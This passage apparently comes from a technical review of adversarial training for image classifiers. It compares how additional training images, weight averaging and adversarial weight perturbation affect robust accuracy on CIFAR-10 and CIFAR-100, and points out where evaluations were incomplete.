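Some other methods have been only partly tested. Robey, Latorre and colleagues tested their BETA-trained networks with one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and Yan and colleagues tested their wavelet network with a different one. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on AWP's best checkpoints but compared best and final checkpoints only under PGD. AWP probably keeps most of its peak robust accuracy to the end of training, since the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT, a closely related method, did so under AutoAttack.

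### Combining data, averaging and weight perturbation

Additional images replace most of the benefit of weight perturbation and, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), about half that of weight averaging:

| Remedy added | Gain without additional images | Gain with additional images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, with TRADES | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
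| Weight averaging | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

(The two AWP figures come from Wide ResNets of different depths, so the comparison is a little loose.)

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that averaging works like an ensemble of recent checkpoints, so it helps more when those checkpoints are all robust. With additional images, robustness no longer declined, and averaging still improved it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* starts from the same hypothesis and uses augmentation to reduce the overfitting. The hypothesis is also consistent with the results for a ResNet-18 that used averaging alone, where robustness still declined late in training.

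This is consistent with the smaller gain from averaging when training uses additional images. The images make the checkpoints better suited to averaging, but they also leave less for averaging to improve. Two RobustBench entries trained with additional images differ only in whether they use averaging, and their robust accuracy is 61.56% without it and 62.54% with it.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also seems to improve robustness beyond what changes in the loss achieve, even without additional images. One CIFAR-100 method uses an ordinary network's predictions to guide the robust one, and its RobustBench accuracy rises from 29.33% to 31.20% with AWP, although the versions with and without AWP were trained at very slightly different radii.

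Liu, Yang and colleagues added PIAT's averaging to five training methods on a larger Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.57 points with PGD training and 3.35 points with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it added 5.48 points with PGD training and 2.49 with TRADES. These gains may overstate the benefit over early stopping, because the CIFAR-10 network they trained with plain PGD had only 47.78% accuracy, while early-stopped Wide ResNets reached 51% to 53% in other studies.

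Changing the loss makes little difference once generated images are plentiful. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images. A newer loss that modifies the Kullback–Leibler term reached 67.73% with the same number of images and the same architecture.
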